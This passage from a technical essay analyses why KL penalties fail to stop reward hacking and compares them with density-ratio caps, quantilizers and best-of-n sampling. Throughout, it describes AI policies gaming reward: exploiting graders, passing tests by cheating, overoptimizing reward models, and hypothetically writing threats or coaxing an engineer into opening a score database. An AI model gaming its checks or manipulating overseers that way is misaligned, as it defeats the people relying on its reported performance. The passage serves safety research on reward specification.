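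*The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026) reports more favorable results for KL regularization. Without it, a model trained on coding tasks exploited the grader 49.8% of the time under a prompt that matched its training. A heavier KL penalty suppressed the hacking, but mainly by preventing useful change, so accuracy stayed within 3 points of the untrained model's. The paper's own method also uses KL(π||β), but β is the initial model's default persona, which would rarely produce a newly discovered exploit. This method suppressed hacking under every prompt tested and kept the accuracy gained from reinforcement learning.

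That result counts against the claim that KL regularization must fail in practice. It is also what we would expect mathematically if the reference model gives the exploit very little probability and the penalty is large compared with the reward for hacking. But none of these experiments separates errors in the imitator from errors in the reward. Human programmers sometimes write code that passes a test without solving the problem, so a model that gives such code some probability may be imitating them accurately.

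## Reward errors that defeat a KL bound even with a perfect imitator

Suppose the company's imitator were perfect, so that β = τ and it gave every email exactly the probability it has among the clerks. The optimized policy could then exploit only errors in the reward. Premise 4 of the safety argument is that bad acts have too little probability left to do much harm or to dominate what the policy optimizes. Whether this is true depends on how large the reward's errors can get and how quickly they become rarer as they get larger.

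### Heavy and light tails

Kwa and colleagues write the proxy reward as U = V + X, where V is the true utility and X is the error. All three vary at random from one of the imitator's emails to the next. The tail function F̄(x) of a random quantity is the probability that it exceeds x, and the quantity is heavy-tailed if

e^(ax) F̄(x) → ∞ as x → ∞, for every a > 0

A distribution has a heavy tail if large values become rare more slowly than under any exponential distribution, and a light tail otherwise. A normal distribution has a light tail, and exceeds its mean by ten standard deviations about once in 10^23 draws. A Pareto distribution whose probability of exceeding x is x^(−3), for x above 1, has a heavy tail. It exceeds 10 once in a thousand draws and 1,000 once in a billion.

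Marks out of ten cannot be heavy-tailed, because they have a maximum. But the reward could be heavy-tailed if the company instead used the sales that its accounting software credits to each email, and a fault occasionally made the software credit far too many. Strictly, this reward has a maximum too, because a model that writes texts of limited length can produce only finitely many of them. Kwa and colleagues, however, count a reward as heavy-tailed if it can get large enough and a heavy-tailed distribution fits it well over its range.

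### A large gain for almost no divergence

The first theorem of Kwa and colleagues is that if the reward is heavy-tailed under the imitator and has a finite mean, some policy has an average reward as high as one likes and a KL divergence as small as one likes. The proof constructs the policy. Shift the scale so that the imitator's mean reward is zero, choose a gain c, and choose a threshold t larger than c. The new policy sends emails that earn more than t with total probability c/t, keeping their relative proportions, and scales down all other emails by a common factor. Its mean reward rises by

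gain = [c/t − F̄(t)] × [mean reward above t − mean reward up to t]

The mean above t is more than t, and the mean up to t is negative because the overall mean is zero. For large t the gain is therefore more than c − tF̄(t), and tF̄(t) shrinks to zero for any distribution with a finite mean. So the gain stays at least about c, however high the threshold. Meanwhile, the divergence is

KL = (c/t) ln[(c/t)/F̄(t)] + (1 − c/t) ln[(1 − c/t)/(1 − F̄(t))]

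The second term goes to zero as t grows. The first is at most (c/t) ln[1/F̄(t)]. If the tail is heavy, then for any positive a, F̄(t) eventually exceeds e^(−a·t), so ln[1/F̄(t)] is less than a·t and the first term is less than a·c. Since a can be as small as we like, the divergence goes to zero.

The following table applies this construction to three reward distributions, with c = 10.

| Reward under the imitator | Mean gain | KL at t = 1,000 | KL at t = 1,000,000 |
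|---|---|---|---|
| Pareto, with tail t^(−3) | about 15 | 0.15 nats | 0.0003 nats |
| Exponential, with tail e^(−t) | about 10 | 9.9 nats | 10.0 nats |
| Normal, with standard deviation 1 | about 10 | 5,000 nats | 5 million nats |

The Pareto gain is 15 because rewards above t average 1.5t. For the normal distribution, other methods can gain 10 with much less KL divergence. Shifting the whole distribution upward, for example, takes 50 nats. But no policy can add more than √(2 KL) standard deviations to a normally distributed reward, which is 0.024 at 0.0003 nats. Kwa and colleagues prove more generally that when the reward has a light tail, a limit on KL divergence limits the gain, and the gain goes to zero as the divergence does.

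The same construction works for a language model if the reward depends only on the finished text. The policy multiplies each text's probability by a factor that depends only on the text's reward, so texts with equal rewards keep their relative probabilities. By the chain rule, the divergence over texts is no larger than the divergence over rewards.

Raising the penalty coefficient λ doesn't help either. The gain can be arbitrarily large while the divergence is close to zero, so the penalized objective has no maximum for any λ. The formula for the best policy is also undefined, because its normalizing sum Z is infinite.

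### Catastrophic Goodhart

Under Goodhart's law, a measure stops being a good measure once people aim at it. Kwa and colleagues use "catastrophic Goodhart" for the extreme case, in which the proxy reward rises without limit while the true utility ends up no higher than the imitator's. This happens when the error in the proxy reward is heavy-tailed and the utility is light-tailed. The heavy tail lets the proxy reward grow even as the divergence goes to zero, where a light-tailed utility must stay close to the imitator's.

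At a threshold of a million, the company's assistant writes 99,999 out of 100,000 emails much as the clerks would. In the remaining one it triggers the accounting fault, which raises credited sales by an average of 15 per email. Hardly any customer would notice. Optimization has achieved nothing, and this catastrophe disappoints the company but is not by itself a danger.

The policy becomes dangerous if the rare emails are also very harmful. The theorem applies to any heavy-tailed quantity, including damage. If the damage from emails that clerks might send has a heavy tail, then policies with almost no KL divergence from the clerks can do arbitrarily large average damage. An optimizer would have a reason to choose such a policy only if the same emails also earned high reward.

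### Light-tailed errors

The results are much better when the error is light-tailed and independent of the utility. The best policy under a KL penalty multiplies the imitator's probabilities by e^(U/λ), which equals e^(V/λ) times e^(X/λ). If V and X are independent, the second factor doesn't affect the distribution of V, so the policy achieves the same utility as it would with a perfect reward and the same λ, and the error only adds to the divergence.

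Suppose utility and error are both normal, with variances of 1 and 4, and λ is 0.5. On average, utility rises by 2 and error by 8, so only a fifth of the apparent improvement is real. But a perfect reward would also have raised utility by 2, with a divergence of 2 nats instead of 10. As λ falls toward zero, utility grows without limit if it has no maximum, which is the positive theorem of Kwa and colleagues. The argument needs e^(X/λ) to have a finite average, so an exponential tail in the error is already too heavy once λ is small enough.

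The result of best-of-n sampling also depends on how heavy the tails of the errors are. Kwa and colleagues simulated it for n up to 65,536, with errors that were usually smaller than the differences in utility. Utility kept rising with normal errors, but with heavy-tailed errors (lognormal or Student-t), in five of six cases it peaked at an n of roughly 100 to 1,000 and then declined. *Whether or Where?* (Gui, Shao and colleagues, 2026) derives the limits as n grows for a utility that has a maximum. With normal errors, the utility of the selected response approaches that maximum. With Laplace errors, whose tails are exponential, it levels off below the maximum, and with heavy-tailed errors it falls back to the average utility of a random response. This fall happens because a very high score is then almost certainly due to a huge error, so it provides no information about utility.

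Even light-tailed error can keep utility from rising indefinitely with the score if the error depends on utility. In an example from Kwa and colleagues, utility is normally distributed with variance 1. The error is normal with variance 4 when utility is between −1 and 1, and zero otherwise, so it is light-tailed and averages zero at every level of utility. But very high scores come almost entirely from responses with utility between −1 and 1, since only they have errors. As the required score rises, average utility should approach 1, not 0 as Kwa and colleagues state, because among responses with equally variable errors, those with higher utility are more likely to reach a high score. Their conclusion still holds, since average utility levels off at 1 however high the score goes.

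Selection can also end up worse than choosing at random. If the errors are normal but vary most where utility is lowest, Gui and colleagues prove that best-of-n sampling eventually selects the worst responses. Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, analyze the case where every answer is right or wrong. Suppose right answers score 1 point higher on average, with a standard deviation of 1, and wrong answers have a standard deviation of 1.2. Selection helps at first because right answers have the higher mean. The best wrong answer catches up with the best right one at roughly

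n = exp[(difference in means)² / (2 × (difference in standard deviations)²)]

which is about 270,000 here, for a divergence of at most 11.5 nats. With a standard deviation of 1.5 for wrong answers, it is only about 7, or 1.1 nats. A KL penalty has the same weakness. If the imitator is right half the time and the larger standard deviation is 1.2, the penalized optimum favors wrong answers once λ is below 0.22.

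This kind of dependence could explain why Gao and colleagues found that optimizing against a reward model eventually lowered quality, even though reward models appear to have light tails. Kwa and colleagues suspect that policies optimized for high error activate features of the reward model that people dislike.

### What the tails of reward models look like

In 2024, Kwa and colleagues measured the tail of the whole reward, because utility and error are hard to observe separately. They argue that a light-tailed reward strongly suggests a light-tailed error, since a heavy tail in the error would have to be cancelled by a heavy tail in the utility. They tested two reward models, Starling 7B-alpha and an OpenAssistant model based on Pythia 1.4B, on sequences of random tokens. They also tested Starling on 16,000 texts written by a Llama 2 chat model.

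The Pythia model's scores for random tokens were close to normally distributed, and so were Starling's scores for Llama's texts. It was unclear whether Starling's scores for random tokens had a heavy tail. The Hill estimator, a standard measure of how slowly a tail falls, was about 0.20 for the highest scores, which would suggest a heavy tail, but it did not settle at a steady value.

Their adversarial search for high-scoring token sequences extended further into the tail of Starling's reward distribution. The best text it found was extremely improbable but scored only 2.24, compared with an average of 0.33 for the Llama model's own texts. If the reward error were heavy-tailed, some texts that improbable would score far higher. The search covered only a tiny part of the possible texts, so it cannot rule out such scores.

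Later work has mostly agreed, but it hasn't tested much further into the tail. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) says that widely used open reward models are often roughly light-tailed on familiar kinds of prompts, and it had to add heavy tails artificially for its experiments on Rényi-regularized training. *Predicting and improving test-time scaling laws via reward tail-guided search* (2026) fitted a normal curve to the top fifth of scores from a newer reward model, Skywork-Reward-V2, at nine points in a small model's attempts at competition mathematics. The curve fitted well, although the rest of each distribution was lopsided or had several peaks. But the heavy-tail theorem depends on one-in-a-billion texts, which are far rarer than the top fifth. *Tail-Shape Estimation in LLM Evaluation Is Fragile* (2026) points out that Kwa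 and colleagues did not fit a generalized Pareto distribution, the usual model for values above a high threshold, or check whether their estimates were stable.

The shape of the score distribution may also be the wrong thing to measure. Gui and colleagues examined 13 reward models on five tasks with checkable answers, using 32 responses to each prompt. In six of the 65 model-task combinations, all in code generation, answers scoring in the top eighth were correct less often than average. With a Starling 7B reward model, the highest-scoring of 32 programs was correct 16.5 percentage points less often than a randomly chosen one, at a KL divergence of at most 2.5 nats. The spread of the top scores was no better than chance at predicting where limiting n, the number of responses sampled, would help. The correctness of the highest-scoring answers was a good predictor, but measuring it requires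 labels.

### Whether training finds the bad policies

The heavy-tail theorem proves that some policies have high reward and low divergence but no extra utility. Training might instead produce a different policy that scores just as well. Kwa and colleagues think reward and divergence will more likely both grow under a fixed KL penalty, in which case utility might grow too.

They are more pessimistic about a hard budget, or a penalty that training adjusts to keep the divergence near a target. They imagine a policy that can change how good its ordinary responses are, how often it exploits an error and how extreme the exploits are. Once most of the reward comes from exploits, the policy can gain by making them more extreme, but it has to reduce divergence elsewhere to stay within budget. It loses little reward by writing worse ordinary responses and a lot by exploiting less often, so they expect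 utility to fall back to about the imitator's level.

Training also has to sample the exploit. If the accounting fault credits more than 1,000 sales for one email in a billion, a training run that samples ten million emails has about a 1% chance of sampling such an email. Smaller faults might still lead the policy toward larger ones.

Kwa and colleagues produced the failure in a small language model by adding an artificial error to its reward. They treated a reward model's score as the true utility and added a heavy-tailed bonus based on how often "the" appeared. Training adjusted the KL penalty to aim for a fixed KL divergence. Midway through, the model wrote reasonable text that used "the" more than usual. Later, its responses contained very little else, and the proxy reward passed a billion. The exploit was easy to learn because ordinary text contains the word and training could increase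 its use gradually. The experiment also does not show that training reaches policies with almost no divergence, like those in the proof.

Clipping the reward at a maximum would have prevented this. Pinsker's inequality limits how far an average can move for a given KL divergence. With a reward between 0 and 10, a policy that diverges by 0.0003 nats can raise the average by at most about 0.12. But clipping can also introduce errors. Kwa and colleagues give the example of a stock-trading agent, which would have no incentive to avoid larger losses once a loss exceeded the limit.

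### A checker that accepts cheats

A reward with a maximum can still lead to a lot of cheating. Suppose a model writes programs and earns 1 for passing a set of tests and 0 for failing. The imitator again matches human programmers perfectly. On one difficult problem, 99% of their programs fail, 0.9% solve it honestly, and 0.1% pass by cheating, for example by recognizing the tests.

Honest solutions and cheats both earn 1, so the best policy under a KL penalty multiplies both probabilities by the same factor and keeps their ratio:

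π*(cheat) / π*(honest) = β(cheat) / β(honest) = 1/9

*Wrong the Same Way* states this for any checker that accepts every correct answer. The ratio of cheats to honest solutions also stays the same at each step of any training method that multiplies probabilities by a factor depending only on the reward. At λ = 0.109, 99% of programs pass and 9.9% are cheats. As λ goes to zero, the share of cheats approaches 10%, a hundred times its original rate, while the divergence approaches only 4.6 nats. A stronger penalty makes cheats and honest solutions rarer in the same proportion.

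The result is worse if the cheats score slightly higher. *GARDO* (He, Ye and colleagues, 2025) shows that, in general, the imitator's ratio is multiplied by e^(d/λ), where d is the difference in reward. If cheats earned 1.05 instead of 1 and λ were 0.01, the factor would be about 148 and cheats would make up 94% of accepted programs. He and colleagues, who train image generators, also see a drawback in preserving the ratio when the rewards are right, because good images that were rare at the start remain rare. They apply the KL penalty only to the roughly 10% of images whose reward looks least trustworthy, and periodically replace the reference model with a recent copy of the policy.

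The ratio of cheats to honest solutions stays the same on each problem, but the overall ratio can change. Suppose two problems are equally common, and programmers solve the easy one honestly in 50% of attempts and the hard one in 0.1%, while cheating in 0.1% of attempts on both. At first, only 0.4% of accepted programs are cheats, because nearly all accepted programs are for the easy problem. If training brings acceptance close to 100% on both problems, cheats make up 0.2% of accepted programs on the easy problem and 50% on the hard one, or about 25% overall.

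These figures describe the mathematical optimum. *Wrong the Same Way* tests how real training departs from it, using a network with about 100,000 parameters that answers 64 single-digit multiplication problems. There were only 100 possible answers, so the researchers could calculate every probability exactly. The checker accepted the correct answer and some wrong ones that the researchers had chosen. At the start, about 13% of accepted answers were wrong.

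The number of problems that accepted the same wrong answer mattered most. When each wrong answer was accepted on only one problem, training reduced the share of wrong answers to 2.5%. When the same wrong answer was accepted on every problem, the share ended at 16% on average, but varied from 2% to 56% between runs. With plain gradient descent, the gap was wider, from 5% to 100%.

This happens because all the problems share one set of weights. Training on a problem where a wrong answer is accepted raises that answer's probability on every problem, and training on a problem where it is rejected lowers it. Giving each problem its own copy of the network removed the effect. A KL penalty pulls training back toward the preserved ratio, so it helps only when training would have amplified the cheats.

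Counting a checker's mistakes can therefore mislead developers. In another test, the researchers compared two repairs that removed the same number of mistakes. Accuracy after training was 98.7% when they removed the wrong answer that the checker accepted on every problem, and 90.9% when they removed scattered mistakes. At a higher learning rate, the gap grew to 38 points. The direction of the effect also depended on the learning rate, and the researchers had planted the mistakes, so it is unclear how much of this applies to large language models.

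### Collecting labels where the optimizer will go

A reward model can be accurate on nearly everything the imitator writes and still be terrible to optimize. *How to post-train on a surrogate* (Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues, 2026) shows this with a simple model. A good response is worth 0 and a bad one −1, but an automated judge gives bad responses a positive score. Suppose the imitator produces bad responses 0.1% of the time and the judge scores them +1. On the imitator's own responses, the judge's mean squared error is only 0.004. But with a KL penalty of λ = 0.1, the optimized policy produces bad responses 96% of the time, at a divergence of 6.4 nats from the imitator.

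Developers often ask people to label a sample of responses, then use the labels to correct the judge. If they draw the sample from the imitator, 1,000 labels will include one bad response on average. The optimizer will produce mostly bad responses, so it makes more sense to label a sample of those.

Envelope sampling, which Dandapanthula and colleagues propose, does this for a range of possible rewards. It considers every reward function within some distance of the current judge and the policy that would result from optimizing each one. It gives each response the highest probability that any of these policies would give it, then rescales these probabilities to sum to one. In practice, developers can optimize a policy against the current judge, sample from it, and reject some of its more probable responses so that unusual ones appear more often. If there are K kinds of bad response with total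 probability ε under the imitator, finding them all this way takes on the order of K log K labels, while sampling from the imitator takes about 1/ε times as many.

They tested the method on a 4-billion-parameter language model that wrote clinical notes from doctor-patient conversations. The judge rewarded complete documentation, including vital signs, so it overrated notes with invented vital signs. Another language model rewrote the judge's instructions after seeing eight labeled notes. When those eight notes came from the original model, 19.8% of the trained model's notes contained at least three invented vital signs. When they came from envelope sampling, the figure was 1.0%, slightly below the untrained model's 1.6%. A stronger language model, rather than physicians, labeled the notes and made the final assessment, so these figures depend on its accuracy.

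In a second test, a model answered trivia questions after a user had suggested a wrong answer. Its error rate was 3.1%, but optimizing it against a judge that rewarded agreement raised this to 37.7%. Correcting the judge with 256 labels drawn from the original model left the error rate above 33%, while 256 from envelope sampling reduced it to 2.1%. The researchers allowed only two answers to each question, so they could calculate the optimized policy exactly.

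The theory assumes that the true reward lies within a known distance of the judge's. Dandapanthula and colleagues concede that developers usually cannot verify this. The people who label the responses must also recognize what is wrong with them. The company could let its optimized assistant draft emails without sending them and ask the clerks to grade the drafts. The clerks would spot a threat immediately, but they might not see the problem with an ordinary-looking email that would get an engineer to open the score database.

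## Capping how much any action's probability may grow

Clerks who grade an assistant's drafts can correct only the errors they recognize. A cap on the density ratio works even if nobody recognizes the harm. The designers choose a number C and require that no course of action become more than C times as likely under the optimized policy as under the imitator:

π(x) ≤ C β(x) for every trajectory x

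The cap limits the optimized policy's probability of each trajectory (everything that happens over a whole episode or lifetime) to at most C times the imitator's. It applies to every trajectory separately, whereas a KL limit restricts only an average. Suppose the imitator threatens a customer with probability q. Adding up the caps for all trajectories that contain a threat shows that the optimized policy makes a threat with probability at most Cq. If C is 100, the probability of an act can rise from one in a million to at most one in ten thousand.

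### What different limits allow

A cap also limits the other common measures of divergence. If no ratio exceeds 100, the KL divergence is at most ln 100, or about 4.6 nats, because an average of logarithms cannot exceed the largest of them. The chi-squared divergence is at most 99 and the total variation distance at most 0.99. But limiting one of these measures does not cap the ratios. The table gives the highest probability that each limit allows for an act to which the imitator gives probability q.

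| What the designers limit | Definition | Limit | Highest probability allowed | If q is one in a million | If q is one in a billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Density ratio | The largest value of π(x)/β(x) | 100 | 100q | 0.01% | 0.00001% |
| Chi-squared divergence | E_β[(π/β − 1)²] | 100 | q + √(100q(1 − q)) | 1.0% | 0.03% |
| KL divergence | E_π[ln(π/β)] | ln 100 | The p above q for which p ln(p/q) + (1 − p) ln[(1 − p)/(1 − q)] = ln 100 | 38% | 25% |
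| Total variation distance | Half the sum of the absolute differences between π(x) and β(x) | 0.99 | q + 0.99 | 99% | 99% |

If an action becomes a thousand times rarer under the imitator, the highest probability the trained policy can give it falls by a factor of 1,000 under the cap and by a factor of about 32 under the chi-squared limit. It falls only from 38% to 25% under the KL limit and hardly changes under the total variation limit. Researchers have also tried chi-squared divergence as a training penalty.

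Total variation performs worst because it measures only how much probability moves, however rare the action is for the imitator. If the policy puts a tenth of its probability on threats, the total variation distance is about 0.1 whether the imitator sends threats once in a million emails, once in a trillion or never. The same change gives a KL divergence of 1.06 nats at one in a million and 2.44 nats at one in a trillion.

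Cohen and colleagues prove a theorem about policies that earn as much expected reward as possible within a limit on total variation distance from the imitator. If such a policy makes an action more likely than the imitator does, that action is optimal for the reward. Suppose the policy had instead raised the probability of a suboptimal action. Moving a small amount of probability from that action to an optimal one would increase expected reward. Removing the probability from the suboptimal action would bring the policy closer to the imitator, and adding it to the optimal action would move the policy away by at most the same amount, so the total distance would not grow. The original policy therefore could not have earned the most reward possible within the limit.

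The theorem holds even if the imitator is perfect. If threats are the only emails that get the maximum score, a total variation limit of 0.1 lets the assistant replace the lowest-scoring tenth of its emails with threats, even though no clerk would ever send one.

### Sampling from the top fraction

Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed the best-known capped policy in a 2016 workshop paper. She called it a quantilizer. MIRI's *New paper* (2015), which announced her work, describes it as a compromise between a human and a maximizer. For a chosen fraction f, a quantilizer

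- ranks everything the imitator might do by proxy reward,
- keeps the top fraction f, measured by the imitator's own probabilities, and
- picks from that fraction at random, in the imitator's proportions.

A 0.01-quantilizer samples from the best-scoring 1% of the imitator's emails. Those emails become 100 times as likely as they were under the imitator, and the rest get zero probability. If one email straddles the boundary, it gets whatever probability is left. In general, a quantilizer that samples from the top fraction f makes no email more than 1/f times as likely as it was under the imitator.

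Let c(x) be the harm from a trajectory, which may be zero but not negative, and let Q be the quantilizer. Then

E_Q[c] = Σ Q(x) c(x) ≤ Σ [β(x)/f] c(x) = E_β[c] / f

The quantilizer's expected harm is thus at most 1/f times the imitator's, or 10 times for a 0.1-quantilizer and 100 times for a 0.01-quantilizer. The designers don't have to know which acts are harmful, as long as they are confident that the imitator does little harm on average.

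The proof uses only the cap, so it covers any policy with the same cap. Among policies that keep expected harm within 1/f times the imitator's for every possible harm function, a quantilizer earns the most expected reward. Any such policy needs a cap of 1/f, because if it made even one email more than 1/f times as likely as the imitator does, all the harm might come from that email, and expected harm would exceed the limit. Under this cap, a policy earns the most expected reward by giving the best-scoring emails all the probability the cap allows and the others none, which makes it a quantilizer.

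A commenter in the discussion *Explained simply quantilizers* considers this theorem the important part of the work, since RLHF already discourages divergence from a base policy. But the theorem assumes that designers know nothing else about the harm. If they know that threats are harmful and can detect them, they can do better by blocking threats outright.

MIRI also considers an old objection to agents that settle for a good result instead of the best one. Such an agent might build a maximizer to do its work, because that is an effective way to get a good result. A quantilizer can avoid this if the base policy would hardly ever hand its work to a maximizer. If the clerks' imitator would do so once in a million episodes, a 0.01-quantilizer would do so at most once in ten thousand.

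### Best-of-n sampling as a cap

Best-of-n sampling is easier to run than a quantilizer, because it only has to rank n responses. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, derive the exact probability of each response. Let F(y) be the chance that one response from the imitator scores no higher than y, and F⁻(y) the chance that it scores strictly lower. If no two responses have equal scores, then

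π_n(y) = F(y)^n − F⁻(y)^n

because y wins when all n responses score no higher than y but not all of them score lower. The difference F(y) − F⁻(y) is β(y), so factoring gives

π_n(y) = β(y) × [F(y)^(n−1) + F(y)^(n−2) F⁻(y) + … + F⁻(y)^(n−1)] ≤ n β(y)

The bracket contains n terms, none larger than 1. Choosing the best of 100 responses therefore imposes a cap of 100.

For n = 100, the upper bound on the KL divergence, ln n − (n − 1)/n, is 3.6 nats, about 1 nat less than the divergence of a 0.01-quantilizer. Beirami and colleagues show that earlier papers were wrong to treat this formula as exact. If the imitator has only two possible responses, each with probability one half, the formula grows without limit as n grows, but the true divergence never exceeds ln 2.

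The gains also level off quickly. The best of n draws from the imitator beats a fresh draw at most n/(n + 1) of the time, because the fresh draw has a 1/(n + 1) chance of being the best of all n + 1. This limit is 99.0% for n = 100 and 99.9% for n = 1,000. Going from 100 to 1,000 adds less than one win per hundred comparisons, but it lets any dangerous act become up to ten times as likely.

A cap does not have to reduce reward much. If the imitator's rewards are normally distributed, the best of 100 responses scores an average of 2.51 standard deviations above the mean, compared with 2.67 for a 0.01-quantilizer and 3.03 for the best policy with a KL divergence of 4.6 nats. Replacing that KL limit with a 100-fold cap gives up an eighth of the possible improvement in reward and lowers the highest probability of a one-in-a-million act from 38% to 0.01%.

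The difference between a KL limit and a cap on probability growth is much larger when rewards are heavy-tailed, because a KL limit then doesn't bound the gain in mean reward. For the Pareto reward with tail x^(−3), the low-divergence policy that Kwa and colleagues construct can make emails scoring above 1,000 ten million times as likely as they are under the imitator. If no email's probability may grow more than 100-fold, no policy can raise the mean reward from the imitator's 1.5 to more than about 7.

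### What a cap restores

If the imitator is close enough to the clerks, a cap limits how often the optimized policy can do things no clerk would do. The bound below follows from the definitions and is not a theorem from Cohen and colleagues.

Suppose that KL(τ||β), measured over whole trajectories, is ε. Let A be the set of trajectories in which someone does what the clerks never do, and let q be its total probability under the imitator. By the data-processing inequality,

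−ln(1 − q) ≤ ε, which gives q ≤ 1 − e^(−ε) ≤ ε

A cap of C multiplies this probability by at most C:

π(A) ≤ C (1 − e^(−ε)) ≤ Cε

Suppose the imitator has a probability of ε = 0.0001 of doing something no clerk would do, and the optimized policy may make any action at most C = 100 times as likely. The optimized policy then has at most a 1% chance of doing such a thing. If a KL budget of ln 100 replaces the cap, the limit is 57%. Lowering it to 1% would take a KL budget of about 0.036 nats, which could improve a normally distributed reward by only 0.27 standard deviations, compared with 2.67 under the cap.

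The bound changes little if the clerks do commit the act very occasionally. If they send a threat in one trajectory out of a million, the capped policy's bound rises from 1% to about 1.06%.

The assumption about ε is demanding because it covers all the imitator's errors over the whole trajectory. If ε is 0.01, a cap of 100 still allows forbidden acts 99.5% of the time.

The bound also averages over situations. Suppose a software fault opens the score database in one trajectory out of 10,000, whatever the assistant does, and the imitator would then tamper with it half the time. The optimized policy can tamper every time the fault occurs, since that only doubles the probability of tampering. The cap does help if the assistant has to cause the fault itself, because it then applies to the probability of both causing the fault and tampering.

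A cap also weakens Theorem 1, which showed that a near-optimal policy can be close to an ideal Bayesian imitator in KL divergence. The proof guarantees only that no sequence of actions is more than 2^Δ times as likely under that policy as under the imitator, where Δ is the extra program length needed to recognize a new event and then optimize. Suppose a policy switches to optimizing with probability α and copies the imitator otherwise. Its density ratio is then at most 1 + α(2^Δ − 1), which stays within the cap if

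α ≤ (C − 1) / (2^Δ − 1)

If Δ is 40 bits and C is 100, the theorem guarantees that the optimizer can switch to optimizing behavior in only about one in 11 billion trajectories. With a KL budget of 10 nats, it could always switch in 36% of them. But the imitator may assign optimizing behavior more probability than the theorem's minimum, and a capped policy could then switch more often. If Δ is only 10 bits, the theorem guarantees that a capped policy can switch in 9.7% of trajectories.

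### Steps, repetitions and combinations

The cap has to cover the whole trajectory, because increases per token multiply. Conversations in the teacher experiment are 256 tokens long. If a policy may make each token up to 1.1 times as likely, it can make an entire conversation 1.1^256 ≈ 4 × 10^10 times as likely. To limit that factor to 100, an equal cap on each token would have to be about 1.018.

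Tracking a running total is less restrictive, because the policy can change a few important tokens a lot and leave the others alone. The program in the teacher experiment already tracked how much of its 10-nat budget remained. If it had also prevented the agent from choosing any token whose log ratio exceeded the remaining budget, no conversation could have become more than e^10, or about 22,000, times as likely as under the imitator. A behavior with a probability of one in a million under the imitator could then have reached at most 2.2%, compared with the 76% that a KL budget of 10 nats allows.

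MIRI's announcement notes that ordinary quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games, and one reason may be that the caps compound. Suppose the assistant quantilizes each email separately with f = 0.01. If the harm from each email is independent of the others, total expected harm is still at most 100 times the imitator's. But suppose three harmless-looking emails, sent in sequence, would persuade an engineer to open the score database, and the imitator would write each one 1% of the time. The imitator would send all three about once in a million attempts, while a policy with a cap of 100 on each email could send them every time.

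To prevent this, the designers could quantilize over everything the assistant will send in a year, but they would then need to rank whole years of email by reward. With best-of-n sampling, they would have to simulate the year's correspondence 100 times, including the customers' replies, to choose one version.

### When the imitator's own harm is large

A cap still allows the probability of any harm the imitator might do to be multiplied by up to the cap. If the imitator's mail had a 1% chance of ruining the company, a cap of 100 would guarantee nothing, because that chance could rise to 100%. In the earlier programming example, 1% of human programs pass the tests and a tenth of those cheat. A 0.01-quantilizer's programs always pass, but 10% of them cheat, compared with 0.1% of human programs, which is the full hundredfold increase the cap allows.

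Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, works out when quantilizing gives the best guarantee. He splits true performance into an explicit reward, which the agent can calculate, and a hidden part that the designers left out. The demonstrators' average hidden loss is at most k. If the hidden part is never positive, the quantilizer's true performance is at least its expected explicit reward minus k/f.

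Choosing f therefore means balancing the higher reward against the larger possible loss. Suppose marks are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, and the clerks' emails do hidden harm worth 0.02 marks on average. Sampling from the top tenth raises the average mark by 1.76 and risks a loss of up to 0.2, so the guaranteed improvement is about 1.56 marks. For the top hundredth, the guaranteed improvement is only 0.67. Sampling from the top thousandth could leave the company almost 17 marks worse off per email, because the hidden harm might be as large as 20 marks.

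The guarantee becomes much weaker if ordinary actions can also have large hidden benefits. The clerks' average hidden loss might then be small only because large harms and benefits cancel out, and a quantilizer could select the harmful actions without the beneficial ones. If an email's hidden benefit can be worth up to 5 marks, Carey's lower bound for a 0.01-quantilizer falls by another 495 marks. If hidden benefits and losses are both unlimited, only pure imitation has any guarantee. If only the benefits are unlimited, either imitation or full optimization gives the best guarantee, depending on the numbers.

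Carey's post *When to use quantilization* (2019) argues that the last case is unrealistic for AI systems, because their actions could do astronomical harm. For a fully general, autonomous task, he thinks it is appropriate to assume that both benefits and losses are unlimited, since actions can have complicated long-term effects. Quantilizing is most plausible for a narrower task where doing somewhat better than a person is enough and the reward or the demonstrations convey everything important.

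The post also warns about methods that add a bonus for probable actions to the reward and then always choose the action with the highest total. Such an agent takes a single action with certainty. If the imitator gave that action a probability of one in 22,000, its density ratio is 22,000, and expected harm could rise by the same factor.

A KL penalty avoids this by spreading probability over many actions. The best policy under a penalty with coefficient λ multiplies the imitator's probability for each response by e^(r/λ), where r is the response's reward, and then rescales the results. If rewards for a single response have a range of R, no response's probability can grow by more than a factor of e^(R/λ). Capping that factor at 100 would require a λ of at least 0.22R.

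### Tests of quantilization

Carey tested quantilizers on three simulated tasks, each with an explicit reward that an optimizer could exploit. A car between two hills was supposed to reach a finish line quickly, but earned reward for being far to the right. A hopping robot was supposed to move forward without falling, but earned reward for leaning forward. In video pinball the explicit reward was the score, and Carey subtracted a hidden penalty for trapping the ball between two bumpers, where it could bounce indefinitely. He ranked recordings of human play by explicit reward and trained networks to imitate the top fraction.

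Ordinary reinforcement learning exploited the reward in all three tasks. The car stayed on the right-hand hill, the robot leaned forward until it fell over, and the pinball player trapped the ball. The quantilizers achieved better true performance than ordinary reinforcement learning in every task, but they clearly outperformed imitation of all the recordings only with the hopping robot, at f = 0.01. They did somewhat worse than imitation in the other two tasks, including pinball, the only task where the theoretical guarantee applied.

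These results are weak evidence about whether a strict cap would work. Carey points out that his quantilizers learned from a sample of demonstrations and only approximated the ideal policy. The top 1% of the 380 pinball recordings is about four games. The hopping robot's network predicted probabilities for three movements at each joint, but the robot made the average of those movements, which is one fixed action per situation. This quantilizer, the most successful in the study, therefore did not satisfy the cap that the theory requires.

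A reader's reply to *When to use quantilization* compares quantilization to paying teachers when their students' test scores pass a threshold, instead of for every extra point. Good teachers who expected to pass anyway would have little reason to teach to the test. Another reply objects that every teacher might already be exploiting the tests as far as possible, in which case their counterfeit performance has no obvious limit.

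The company would have this problem if it had paid its clerks according to their marks. Suppose one in fifty of their emails hinted that the customer would get a refund for giving a ten. A perfect imitator would drop the same hint equally often, and if those emails scored highest, a 0.01-quantilizer would write only emails of that kind.

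## Chi-squared and Rényi penalties

A KL limit allows a few enormous density ratios, and a cap forbids them. Some divergences lie between the two because they make large ratios very expensive. KL averages the logarithm of the density ratio over what the policy does, and the chi-squared divergence averages the ratio itself:

χ²(π||β) = E_π[π/β] − 1 = E_β[(π/β − 1)²]
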